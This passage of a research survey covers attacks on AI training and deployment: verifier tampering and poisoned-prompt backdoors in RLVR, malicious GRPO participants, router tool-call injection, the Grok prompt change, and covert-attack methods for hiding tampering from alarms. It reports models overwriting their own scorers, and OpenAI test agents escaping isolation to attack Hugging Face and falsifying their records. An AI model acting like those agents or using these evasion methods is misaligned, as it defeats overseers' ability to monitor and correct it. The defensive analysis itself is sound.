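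Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that an owner cannot, in general, find a rogue rule by studying the logs if the logs hold no information about correctness beyond the verifier's scores.

The argument compares a situation in which every passing answer is correct with one in which some passing answers are wrong. The verifier gives the same scores in both, so training produces the same logs with the same probabilities. Any alarm based only on the logs must therefore go off equally often in both situations. For the same reason, no method that relies on the logs alone can be guaranteed to make wrong passing answers rarer without also making correct ones rarer.

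The proof assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. An opponent who inverts the scores breaks that assumption, but this doesn't help the owner, because it only adds possibilities that the owner can't distinguish using the logs.

Average reward can therefore rise while the model gets worse. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 70% while the share of passing answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%, correct answers fall from 45% to 42% of all answers. In an experiment by Moya and colleagues, a language model's reward rose while its correctness fell.

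Their remedy is to audit some of the passing answers by checking independently whether they are correct, then use the results to adjust training. In the experiment, this reversed the decline. Undoing a deliberate rule might take a lot of auditing. Gupta and Joshi report that Egashira and colleagues had to use a trusted verifier at every second training step to prevent collapse, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. And if the auditors use the answer key that the opponent edited, they will confirm the opponent's answers.

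### Poisoned prompts and an honest verifier

An opponent can also plant a backdoor without altering the verifier. In *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the attacker controls only about 200 prompts added to a training set of 8,000 to 13,000, which is much weaker access than control of the verifier.

Each poisoned prompt combines an ordinary problem, such as a maths question, with a harmful request. It also contains instructions and worked examples that lead the model to stop as soon as it refuses, before it reaches the maths. The verifier checks only the maths, and checks it correctly. But an answer that refuses contains no solution and scores 0, while one that complies and solves the problem scores 1. If two of eight answers do both, they get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58.

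The attack depends on the model complying occasionally at the start. Guo and colleagues therefore tried candidate prompts on other models first. They kept prompts that sometimes produced an answer both harmful and correct, and preferred those whose results varied most, because a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score. On one set of harmful requests, the finished backdoor worked 59.0% of the time. That rate was 42.6% without the preference for varied results and 9.3% without the check for answers that were both harmful and correct.

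They tested five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on maths, science and coding tasks. With the trigger present, the poisoned models produced harmful answers 60.5% to 76.3% of the time, compared with 9.0% to 24.6% for the original models. (The abstract gives an average of 73%, but the fifteen results average 69%.) Models trained on clean data produced harmful answers 10.7% to 25.8% of the time with the trigger present. Without it, the poisoned models were about as safe as the clean ones and did about as well at their ordinary tasks.

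About 200 prompts were enough regardless of the size of the training set, whereas the attacks on stored preferences in the previous section needed more flipped labels as the preference file grew.

Four defences lowered the success rate by only about 10% on average. Two of them, CleanGen and CROW, are designed for backdoors, and they worked much better against a backdoor that Guo and colleagues planted in a 3-billion-parameter model by supervised fine-tuning. With CleanGen, that backdoor worked on 28.5% of prompts and the RLVR backdoor on 57.0%. With CROW, the rates were 23.5% and 61.0%. The RLVR backdoor also survived in a small model that reasons at length before it answers, and it worked slightly more often when the reasoning was longer.

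Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the attack's trigger is a long set of instructions, which makes it easier to detect than the short phrases used in fine-tuning attacks. An opponent who controlled the verifier would not need such a long trigger, because the verifier could give a point for compliance whenever a chosen phrase appeared.

### A malicious participant in shared training

Several parties can run GRPO together by exchanging answers as text. Each participant scores all the answers on its own computer and updates its own copy of the model. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studies the case where one of four participants is malicious. The attacker supplies a quarter of the answers and can read the reward function and the answer key, but cannot edit them or anyone else's model.

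The attack works because the verifier checks only the format and the final result, and GRPO applies the same advantage to every token of an answer. If the attacker adds a strange sentence to a correct solution, the solution still passes, and the honest models learn the sentence along with the maths.

Blagoev and colleagues trained models with 1.5 billion parameters for 100 rounds, with twelve answers to each question, and repeated each experiment five times. They also tried two defences. The first, a token check, tested whether the shared model could plausibly have written each piece of the text. The second used a larger language model as a judge and gave no reward to answers the judge considered malicious.

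| What the attacker taught | Effect on the honest models | Token check | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insert a fixed phrase into the reasoning | Nearly 100% of answers within 40 rounds | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Write that 2 and 2 make 5 | About 90% success | Did not stop it | Models unlearned it after about 50 rounds |
| Import the attacker's code library | Over 50% of answers | Stopped it | Stopped it |
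| Write needlessly long answers | More than twice the normal length | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The attacker took its long answers from the trained model itself, so they contained nothing unusual for the token check to detect. The answers were also correct, so there was no clear basis for the judge to reject them. Blagoev and colleagues suggest a length limit suited to each task.

The judge accepted only 3.75% of the answers with the inserted phrase and 1.54% of those with false sums, but it also accepted only about 75% of good honest solutions. A larger judge accepted 96% of the honest solutions but also 37% of the answers with the phrase.

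Hiding the answer key didn't stop the attack. The attacker could generate many solutions, take the most common result as the likely answer, and build the poisoned solution around it.

In one version of shared training, each participant chooses its own questions and writes the whole group of answers. An attacker gains nothing by making every answer pass, because equal scores give every answer an advantage of zero. If a share f of the G answers pass, their advantages add up to G × √(f(1 − f)), which is largest when f is one half. Blagoev and colleagues therefore recommend that the attacker fill half the group with poisoned solutions and half with gibberish. If only one fifth of the answers pass, the total is still 80% of the maximum.

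Attacks by outside annotators, participants who only submit answers, and outsiders who contribute poisoned prompts to a public data set are closer to input spoofing. Adding the same prompts to a private file on the owner's host fits Manheim's definition of goal co-option better.

### Whether verifiable rewards remove the opening

Sanderson and colleagues, who left GRPO out of their experiments, describe it as "essentially robust to preference data poisoning by construction", because training with rule-based rewards uses no external preference labels. They add that this claim assumes centralised training with a trusted compute provider.

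This is right about preference labels, since nobody can flip a label that doesn't exist, but the training can still be poisoned. Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor through the prompts, without tampering with the verifier or relying on malicious participants. The assumption of a trusted provider also excludes goal co-option, in which the opponent runs the computers and can rewrite the verifier.

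Switching to verifiable rewards may even make such an opponent's work easier. Reversing a preference across a large file means flipping many records, whereas one condition added to a verifier's code applies to every answer the verifier grades. But an owner can read a short verifier in full, or compare it with a clean copy, far more easily than thousands of human judgements.

The advantage is smaller when the verifier is a language model, as it often is for medical questions or open-ended writing. Gupta and Joshi cite work in which such judges approved a single colon as an answer. If developers train the judge on labelled examples, an opponent can flip those labels too.

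### When a model attacks its own scorer

A model in training sometimes has enough access to change the verifier. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It ended up cheating in 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems correctly. In another experiment, where models could overwrite the tests, two of eight learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. These models tampered with their own rewards, with no opponent involved.

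In a much larger case in July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills at the time and had meant to keep them isolated from the internet. OpenAI says in its technical report that the attack was unintended and a by-product of the agents' attempts to complete the tests.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the incident with access to OpenAI's records. According to its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had mistakenly been given impossible tasks, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer. METR concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at learning how the scorer worked, and less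 at stealing answers. OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' belief that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce answers that would pass, but they believed the scorer would also read their records to check how they had obtained the answers. As far as METR understands, OpenAI never ran that check. Keeping the scoring method secret therefore didn't protect it, and may have given the agents a reason to look further. They also tried to falsify their records, and METR found small successful falsifications in about 7% of the records it evaluated.

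The agents were trying to pass the tests that OpenAI had set. No outsider had changed their scores or given them a new goal, so their goals were not co-opted. The incident also happened during an evaluation, whereas the attacks described above change what a model learns during training. Earlier training may have contributed, however. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI found evidence that it had inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the incident.

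The distinction matters less to the owner of a scoring system than it does in theory. If an agent can reach the scorer from its test environment, an outsider who takes over that environment can reach it too, and may have different aims. Hugging Face also stores data that other developers download for training. An opponent who could edit those files could change the answer keys used to train models whose own hosts were secure.

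## Rewriting the instructions and outputs of a deployed model

Tampering with an answer key or verifier works because training turns scores into changes in the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour. With GRPO, each update is roughly

new weights = old weights + step size × average of (A_i × the direction that makes answer i more likely)

The reward function affects only the advantages, A_i. When training ends, the developer stops running this update and deploys the weights as a fixed file. The model then draws each answer y from

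y ~ π_θ(· | s, x)

Here θ stands for the weights, s for the standing instructions the operator puts before every conversation, and x for the conversation so far. The formula contains no reward, so rewriting the reward function at this stage does not change the answers unless the model reads its rewards as part of x, as the in-context learners described earlier do. Otherwise, the edit would matter only if the developer used the same function for another round of training.

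An opponent can still change s, θ, or the answer y on its way to the user. Suppose an online shop uses a language model to help customers, and a customer asks for the cheapest kettle.

| What the opponent changes | What happens in the shop | How long it lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reward function | Nothing | No effect |
| Standing instructions | The model reads an added line about promoting one brand, and recommends it | Until someone restores the instructions |
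| Weights | The model favours the brand without any instruction | Until someone replaces the file |
| Output | The model names the cheapest kettle, but the customer sees a different one | Until the interception stops |

### The change to Grok's prompt

A chatbot's system prompt is its standing instructions, written in ordinary text. The model reads the prompt together with the user's message, so one added sentence can affect every conversation. Of Manheim's three models, changing the prompt most closely resembles reward function modification, because the operator of a finished model uses the prompt to tell it what to do. But a new prompt takes effect without training.

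Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that answers posts on the social network X. In a statement quoted by 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025. xAI said the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and violated its policies.

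Grok brought up the claim that a "white genocide" is taking place in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. A baseball podcast asked about a player's statistics and got an answer about South Africa. SpaceDaily reported that when another user asked how many times HBO had changed its name, Grok answered briefly and then moved on to "white genocide".

Users noticed because the replies were public and had nothing to do with their questions. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, the replies stopped within a few hours and someone deleted many of them, but xAI took more than a day to explain what had happened. An instruction that affected only questions about South Africa would probably have attracted much less attention.

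When a user asked Grok why it kept raising the subject, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to. Grok could report the instruction because it was part of the text Grok was reading, but Grok had no way to determine who had written it.

xAI said that whoever made the change had circumvented its existing review process for prompts, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. It reversed the change and promised additional checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review. The Decoder (2025) adds that Grok's prompts have since appeared on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. Outsiders can now look for suspicious lines in the published version, though they can't confirm that Grok is running the same text.

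If xAI's account is right, this is a clear case of goal co-option by someone with inside access. But the evidence that nobody in charge approved the change is xAI's own statement. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI did not say what had happened to the people responsible, and The Decoder notes that the company had given the same explanation for an incident in February. If the owner had ordered the change, Grok would have behaved the same way, but there would have been no opponent.

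### Altered weights

An opponent who can write to the host can replace the finished model with one that has different weights, or offer an altered model for others to download. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that models on public hubs can contain backdoors. An altered model could behave like those in Guo and colleagues' experiments, which gave harmful answers to most prompts that included the trigger. Guo and colleagues planted the backdoor through the training data, but an opponent with access to the host could train the altered model elsewhere and swap the files after the owner's training had finished. The swap would be harder to spot than a line added to a prompt, because nobody can find a backdoor by reading billions of weights. Testing the altered model would reveal the backdoor only if the tests happened to include the trigger.

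### One tool call through a router

Intercepting outputs matters more when software acts on them. A coding agent is a program on the user's machine that sends a task to a language model and carries out the replies. To run a command or change a file, the model writes a tool call, a structured message that names a tool and specifies its inputs. The agent then runs the tool with the permissions the user has granted.

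Many agents reach their model through an API router, a service that accepts requests in one format and forwards them to one of several providers. Routers let people use one account for many models, pay less, or reach models that are unavailable in their country. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a separate one to the provider.

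Suppose a user asks the agent to fix a bug, and the model responds with a tool call to run the project's tests.

| Where the tool call is | Form | Who can change it without detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The provider's servers | Readable | The provider |
| The connection from provider to router | Encrypted | Nobody |
| The router | Readable | The router's operator, or anyone who has taken it over |
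| The connection from router to user | Encrypted | Nobody |
| The user's machine | Readable | Anyone who controls that machine |

At the router, the opponent can replace the command or add a second one. The router then encrypts the result and sends it on.

The encryption works correctly. It lets the agent verify that the message came from the router and that nobody altered it in transit. The opponent doesn't need to break or redirect the connection, because the user entered the router's address in the agent's settings.

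The agent never sees the original call, and the altered one can name the same tool and follow the same format. Providers could solve this by signing their responses, but *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) found no major provider that signs its tool calls.

A request may also pass through several routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026), a blog post that draws on the full text of Liu and colleagues' study, repeats their example of a developer who buys access to a model from a reseller. The reseller buys from a wholesaler. The wholesaler uses a large routing service, which contacts the company that runs the model. All four can read and change the messages, but the developer chose only the reseller.

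After running the command, the agent sends the result back to the model through the same router, which can edit that message too. The model may therefore receive a normal report on the tests it asked for, even though the user's machine ran something else.

### Testing 428 routers

Liu and colleagues published their study of such routers in April 2026. They bought access to 28 routers from sellers on the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify. They also collected 400 free routers from public communities.

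For each router, they registered an account and connected a coding agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it could do no harm. The agent worked on randomly selected tasks that involved running commands, installing packages and editing files. The sandbox executed every tool call the router returned and recorded network connections, file changes and unusual processes. A second AI agent reviewed the suspicious runs and classified each as harmless rewriting, potentially malicious or confirmed malicious.

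The researchers counted a router as injecting code only if it changed a tool call into a command or software package that an attacker controlled. They also planted credentials in the traffic, including keys for Amazon's cloud service AWS, and checked whether anyone later used them.

| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Injected malicious code into tool calls | 1 (3.6%) | 8 (2.0%) |
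| Used a planted AWS credential | 0 | 17 (4.3%) |
| Took cryptocurrency with a planted key | 0 | 1 (0.3%) |

The paid routers don't appear to be safer, but one case in 28 gives little evidence of how common injection is. Even if the 28 had been a random sample, the result would be compatible with any rate from about 0.1% to 18%.

Nine is also a minimum, because a router may behave normally during a test and maliciously later. Two of the free routers injected code only under particular conditions. But the nine routers may involve fewer than nine attackers, because a reseller may pass on responses from a malicious router further along the chain. In that case, the test shows that the route is unsafe but not who is responsible.

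Stealing credentials uses the same access but isn't goal co-option in itself, because a router can copy a password without changing what the model or the agent does. The thefts do show that router operators, or people with access to their systems, read the traffic and act on what they find. The stolen cryptocurrency was worth less than $50.

The sample covers the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source programs account for most of the free ones. Crosley reports that the study left out business and invitation-only services. The study's definition of a router also includes Amazon Bedrock and Azure OpenAI Service, so the 2% figure can't be assumed to hold for routers in general.

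### Honest-looking routes with strangers in them

Liu and colleagues also ran two experiments on how an opponent could intercept someone else's requests without running a popular router.

In the first, they deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators gather. Other people used the key to generate 100 million tokens (pieces of text, each about three quarters of an English word) with GPT-5.4. The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The researchers couldn't always tell whether a router operator or someone else had picked up the key.

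In the second, they set up poorly secured routers on 20 web domains and 20 internet addresses. These decoys received more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts, and other services then began sending real users' traffic through them. The decoys handled about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* gives the same figures and adds that 398 projects or computers were involved.

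The researchers could have injected commands into all 440 sessions. In 401 of them, or 91%, the agent ran tool calls without asking the user for approval, so an altered command could have run immediately. The researchers did not alter the sessions and, according to Crosley, kept only summary data and scrambled identifiers.

These figures show how little effort it can take to get control of other people's sessions. The users had chosen other routers and couldn't see that their requests were passing through the decoys. The figures don't measure how often attacks happen, because the researchers created the openings themselves.

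### A smaller study that found no injected code

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, tested 20 routers that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They screened 3,332 responses to ordinary requests about code and software installation and confirmed no injected content.

This is consistent with the April results. If 2.1% of routers inject code, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, there is about a 65% chance that a random set of 20 contains none. Neither sample was random, though. Wu and colleagues looked for services with English interfaces and payment by card or PayPal, which excludes much of the market that Liu and colleagues studied. They also sent standalone requests without running the tool calls, so they could have missed attacks that depend on a longer session or a working agent.

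They did find other discrepancies. In the first round, four routers returned tool calls even though the request had disabled tool use. None did so when the researchers repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. A program that executed those calls would have acted against the user's explicit instructions, though the study doesn't establish that anyone intended this.

Five routers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official service did for identical requests. Even 4,200 tokens is roughly 3,000 words, so the routers may be adding hidden instructions before requests reach the model. They might instead be adding a wrapper that they openly advertise, or reporting the wrong number. At the one router where the researchers could check the extra tokens against an account balance, the user paid for them.

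A router can also send the request to a different model. For the user, this has the same effect as replacing the weights, but no one's weight file is altered. Wu and colleagues compared the routers' answers to knowledge questions with official answers. In the first round, they flagged differences at seven of ten low-price routers and two of ten others. Altered settings or instructions could also have caused these differences. Seven of the 35 router-model combinations they tested twice gained or lost a flag in the second round.

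Substitution could affect research as well as software. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers to access language models. If a service supplied the wrong model, researchers who relied on it would have drawn conclusions about a model they had not tested.

### What an injected command does to a coding agent

Liu and colleagues measured what routers send. They also built their own malicious router and confirmed that altered tool calls almost always reached four agent programs in a valid form. However, a call that arrives may still fail to run. In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues followed the altered calls through to the user's machine.

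They recorded coding agents working on three real bug reports from SWE-bench Lite, then replayed the provider's recorded responses and inserted one malicious tool call at a random point in each run. Because the responses were replayed, any difference in the agent's behaviour came from the insertion and not from the model giving a different answer.

The researchers wrote 400 malicious calls by hand, 100 in each of four categories: running harmful code, introducing bugs, leaking private data, and adding unsafe dependencies. They tried four ways of inserting the calls. The table gives the results for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

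| What the router did | Injected calls blocked | Average time per turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Replaced the whole response with the malicious call | 0% | 15.6 seconds |
| Kept the response and added the call at the end | 0% | 22.1 seconds |
| Added the call and rewrote the explanation to match | 0% | 39.1 seconds |
| Used a model to generate a new response that included the call | 0% | 36.8 seconds |

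Codex, Cursor and OpenCode also blocked nothing, so all 19,200 injected calls went through (1,200 runs for each combination of agent and method). The subtler methods were slower, but the comparison has no untampered runs, so it doesn't show whether a user would notice the delay.

The last method would be difficult to use against providers that keep their model weights private, because the router has to run the model twice, once with the malicious call in its instructions and once without, and combine the probabilities for each next token. An outside router can do this only with an open model. The other methods don't have this limitation.

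In these first tests, the agent ran commands without approval. Fu and colleagues then tried more restrictive settings, which made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode, for instance, is supposed to only read files, but it enforces this through instructions to the model. The router injects the call, so it doesn't matter whether the model would have obeyed them. Some agents ask a model to review commands before running them, but that request passes through the same router.

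The experiments did not use Claude Code's default setting, in which the user approves actions, because they were meant to test automated execution. The 0% therefore does not show that a person reading each command would miss an attack.

The researchers also measured how often Claude Code still fixed the bug after the router replaced one response. Success fell by only 0.91 percentage points with two DeepSeek models, and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. The smaller differences may be noise, because there were only three tasks and each pair of task and malicious call was run once. But it seems clear that an agent can run a harmful command and still complete its task, so a developer who checks only whether the tests pass could easily miss the attack.

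### The LiteLLM compromise

Organisations that run their own router don't have to trust an unknown operator, but attackers can still compromise the router's software. LiteLLM is a widely used program for hosting a router. On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of it, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI, the public repository for Python software.

*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran when preparing new releases. LiteLLM had not fixed which version of Trivy to use, so its system ran a compromised one. The attackers took the passwords for publishing LiteLLM, which were available in the same environment. Liu and colleagues attribute the incident to "dependency confusion", in which an installer fetches an attacker's package instead of the intended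 one. LiteLLM's account is more specific and probably more reliable, though the company presented it as its understanding at the time.

The malicious code searched for passwords, access keys and other secrets and sent them to a web address that looked like LiteLLM's. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that customers using its hosted service or official Docker image (a ready-made copy of the software) were not affected, and that its source code on GitHub was clean. The attackers had changed only the packages that people downloaded, so inspecting the public code would not have revealed the attack.

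LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, starting at 10:39 UTC, before PyPI blocked them. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* puts the block at 13:38, almost three hours after the first upload. It also says the software company FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, after LiteLLM's 40 minutes would have ended. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says the company was the first to report the attack to PyPI, so the longer period seems more likely. LiteLLM itself advises anyone who installed the software between 10:39 and 16:00 to check for infection.

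Crosley reports that Liu and colleagues cite this incident as an example of large-scale tool-call injection, since whoever controls the router software can rewrite every tool call that passes through it. The attackers could have done this, but the code LiteLLM describes stole secrets, and LiteLLM's account contains no evidence that anyone used it to alter a model's responses. The incident is better evidence of how an opponent can get control of a trusted router than of an opponent intercepting a model's outputs.

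LiteLLM replaced its keys, separated the stages of its release process and began signing releases. In August it fixed another flaw, which Crosley describes, that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider keys to any destination they chose. Such a user could obtain keys like the one Liu and colleagues leaked without taking over the router.

### Why testing the model finds nothing

An opponent who replaces a robot's actions during training can eventually stop, because the robot learns to choose the target action. A model with fixed weights learns nothing lasting from a router's changes, so the router has to interfere in every session, and the number of changes grows in proportion to use. This would be a serious disadvantage if the opponent had to make each change by hand, but a program can alter a message with very little computation.

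The interference also leaves no trace in the model. The provider's model produces an output y, and the router changes it to ρ(y) before it reaches the user. Even if the provider runs many safety tests on the model and examines every weight, it will learn only about y. Similarly, a developer who tests the model with the original prompt won't learn how it behaves with an altered one. A useful test has to include the prompt, routers and agent that real users have.

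The model's behaviour can still change within a session. When the agent reports the result of an altered command, that report becomes part of the model's input, x, and the model bases its next answers on it. The effect ends with the conversation unless a developer later uses the recorded sessions as training data. The next model is then trained to imitate the altered tool calls, and the effects of the interference can continue after the router that caused it is removed.

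## How tampering stays hidden

A router that replaces a coding agent's command can also falsify the report that goes back to the model. An opponent can do the same to any system whose commands and reports both pass through machines the opponent controls. Under some conditions, no analysis of the victim's own data can expose the tampering.

### A false history that could be true

A learning agent knows the world only through the actions it chose and the observations and rewards it received. If an opponent controls every channel that carries these signals, it can pass the agent's actions to a simulation of another world and send back the simulated observations, while making the real robot do something else.

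If the simulation is accurate, every history is as likely under tampering as it would be for an untampered agent in the simulated world. Any test that uses only the history must therefore raise the alarm equally often in both cases, as in Moya and colleagues' proof about training logs. A test that caught 95% of these attacks would also give a false alarm in 95% of untampered runs in that world.

For example, when the warehouse robot chooses the long route, the opponent could send it over the walkway and supply images and rewards from an earlier trip along the long route. The robot's log would then look like that of an ordinary delivery. The combined attack on rewards and actions is a partial example of this kind of hiding, because the agent's log matches one recorded without tampering in a world where departing from the target policy earns no immediate reward.

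The argument depends on what the opponent can do and what the owner knows.

| The opponent must be able to | The disguise fails if |
| --- | --- |
| Alter everything the owner's test relies on | One sensor reports by a route the opponent can't reach, or a person goes and looks |
| Imitate a world that the owner thinks possible | The owner knows something that rules that world out |
| See each action before answering it | The victim's actions bypass the opponent |
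| Produce the false observations in time | The simulation is too slow or too crude |

In practice, whether tampering stays hidden probably depends most on what the owner knows. An opponent can easily imitate some world, but it is harder to imitate the one the owner expects. If the owner knows that the warehouse has 40 shelves, a log that shows only 30 will reveal the tampering.

Someone who controls the whole host may not need to disguise their tampering, because they can switch off the alarm or rewrite the log. Disguise matters more when the owner runs the checks on a separate machine. Control engineers have studied this arrangement closely in systems where a network separates a physical process from its controller and alarm.

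### Undetectable attacks

Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, give an exact version of the argument for systems such as power grids and water networks. They call an attack undetectable if the system could have produced the same readings in normal operation. In symbols, an attack u is undetectable if

y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t

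for some starting states x₁ and x₂. Here y(x, u, t) is the reading at time t when the system starts in state x and the attacker injects u. On the right-hand side the attacker injects nothing, so the readings are honest.

The "other world" is now the same system with a different starting state. The opponent has far fewer histories to imitate than in the general argument, because the owner knows the system's equations and can reject any history that violates them.

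Pasqualetti and colleagues assume a linear system, in which the effects of different causes add up. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left then gives a simpler condition. An attack is undetectable if, from some starting state, the attack alone would keep every reading at zero forever.

Whether tampering is detected also depends on which check the owner uses. Suppose a tank has two level sensors and loses a tenth of its water every minute. Someone secretly adds water, and a minute later both sensors have gone from 10 to 12. A static check only compares readings taken at the same moment, so it finds nothing wrong because the sensors agree. A dynamic check also uses the equations for how the level changes over time, so it compares the reading of 12 with a predicted level of 9. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that no static check can detect an attack that changes only the physical state.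 A dynamic check can, unless the attack keeps the readings consistent with the equations at every moment.

These results describe a worst case, in which the attacker knows the system's equations and complete state and has unlimited computing power. Any attack that is undetectable without sensor noise remains undetectable with it, and noise also lets the attacker hide some changes that the owner could otherwise detect.

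### Subtracting the evidence

A covert attack changes what a system does and alters the reports of its behavior so that they look normal. Control engineers generally use the term for a method introduced in *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (Smith, 2011). The opponent adds a signal to the commands, predicts its effect on the sensors, and subtracts that effect from the readings.

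Consider a system that keeps 0.9 of its state at each step:

next state = 0.9 × state + command

The opponent secretly adds 1 to every command. After one step, the state is 1 higher than it should be. After two steps it is 0.9 × 1 + 1 = 1.9 higher, and after three it is 0.9 × 1.9 + 1 = 2.71 higher. The deviation tends to 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10.

To hide this, the opponent runs a copy of the equation that starts at 0 and receives only the added 1. The copy also gives 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on. Subtracting these numbers from the true readings leaves the readings the controller would have received without the attack. The controller therefore makes no correction, and the deviation remains.

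The opponent's copy of the system starts at 0 because it tracks only the effect of the opponent's own interference, so the opponent doesn't need to know the system's true state. *Towards Distributed Accommodation of Covert Attacks in Interconnected Systems* (2020) cites a proof by Barboni and colleagues that such an attack stays covert at all times if the copy is perfect and starts at 0.

Sources disagree about what else the opponent has to know. Teixeira, Shames and colleagues write in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries* (2012) that a covert attack requires full knowledge of the physical process, the controller and the alarm. Smith's derivation uses only a model of the process. Smith seems to be right, because however the controller and the alarm work, they receive the same readings as they would without an attack.

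### What an imperfect model gives away

If the opponent wrongly believes that the system keeps 0.85 of its state, the copy approaches 1 / (1 − 0.85) = 6.67, so the opponent subtracts too little.

| Step | True deviation | Amount subtracted | Error that shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 1.85 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 2.71 | 2.57 | 0.14 |
| 10 | 6.51 | 5.35 | 1.16 |
| 30 | 9.58 | 6.62 | 2.96 |
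| Eventually | 10 | 6.67 | 3.33 |

These figures are for a controller that keeps sending the same commands. A real controller would detect the rising readings and try to lower them.

The attack is still possible with an inaccurate model, but the opponent can hide less damage. Suppose the owner's alarm goes off only for errors above 0.5, because ordinary noise can cause errors up to that size. The opponent can stay below that limit by adding less than 1 to each command.

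| Opponent's estimate of 0.9 | Most it can add per step | Largest hidden deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| 0.89 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| 0.899 | 5.05 | 50.5 |
| 0.9 | No limit | No limit |

The last row is consistent with *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, a 2025 review by Anand, Nguyen and colleagues. They write that the damage from a covert attack is unbounded when the attacker knows the system perfectly. They therefore consider the attacker's imperfect knowledge critical to any useful estimate of the damage.

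Smith argues that a model is good enough if its error is smaller than the error the controller can tolerate. That condition seems better suited to keeping the system stable than to hiding the attack. Many controllers would tolerate the small difference between 0.85 and 0.9, but it still produces a visible error. Smith leaves a more detailed account of the limit to future work.

He tested the method on a simulation of two irrigation canals, 2 and 4 kilometres long, with a sluice gate at the head of each. The opponent wanted to keep the water in the first canal 0.1 metres below the level the operator had set. Fifty minutes into the simulation, the true level began to drop from 0.64 to 0.54 metres, while the reported level stayed close to 0.64. When the operator later raised the target to 0.94 metres, the reported level rose to match it, but the true level settled at 0.84.

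The disguise's one flaw was that when the attack began, the reported level in the second canal was off by up to 0.03 metres for about ten minutes. Smith says that noise and small disturbances would hide this error, and that it was much smaller than the effect of a disturbance he introduced later. But he puts the effect of that disturbance on the first canal at only about 0.02 metres, so the comparison isn't very convincing. The simulation also left out sensor noise, so it didn't test whether noise would hide the error.

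### What spoils the disguise

Smith's method relies on effects adding up, but in real systems they often don't. Suppose the system in the example is a tank that overflows at 6 above normal. The true deviation then stops at 6, but the opponent's linear copy continues towards 10, so the reported level sinks to 4 below normal. *A Variational Autoencoder Framework for Robust, Physics-Informed Cyberattack Recognition* (Aftabi, Li and Ramanan, 2023) describes an attack that avoids this problem by simulating everything the sensors should show and replacing the readings completely. This requires a good simulator of the whole subsystem.

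The effects of tampering can also spread beyond the opponent's reach. Aftabi and colleagues study a power network in which the attacker controls one region and can't alter the readings from the others. The owner might detect the attack from those other readings, but this is difficult because the attacker has already altered the most informative ones, and the rest don't clearly show whether there is an attack or where it is.

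A single protected sensor can be enough to stop an attacker from hiding tampering completely. *Actuator Security Indices Based on Perfect Undetectability* (2018) calls an attack perfectly undetectable if it leaves no trace in the sensor measurements, and allows for sensors that the attacker can't alter. Anand and colleagues describe a related measure, which counts how many other components an attacker must take over to hide the misuse of a particular actuator. For a pump that fills a tank with one level sensor, the count is one. A second sensor raises it to two, and if the attacker can't alter that sensor, no attack on the pump alone can be perfectly undetectable.

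The count is hard to compute for large networks, and it can change sharply when the network changes. Anand and colleagues warn that a secure power grid may become insecure when a small local grid disconnects from it.
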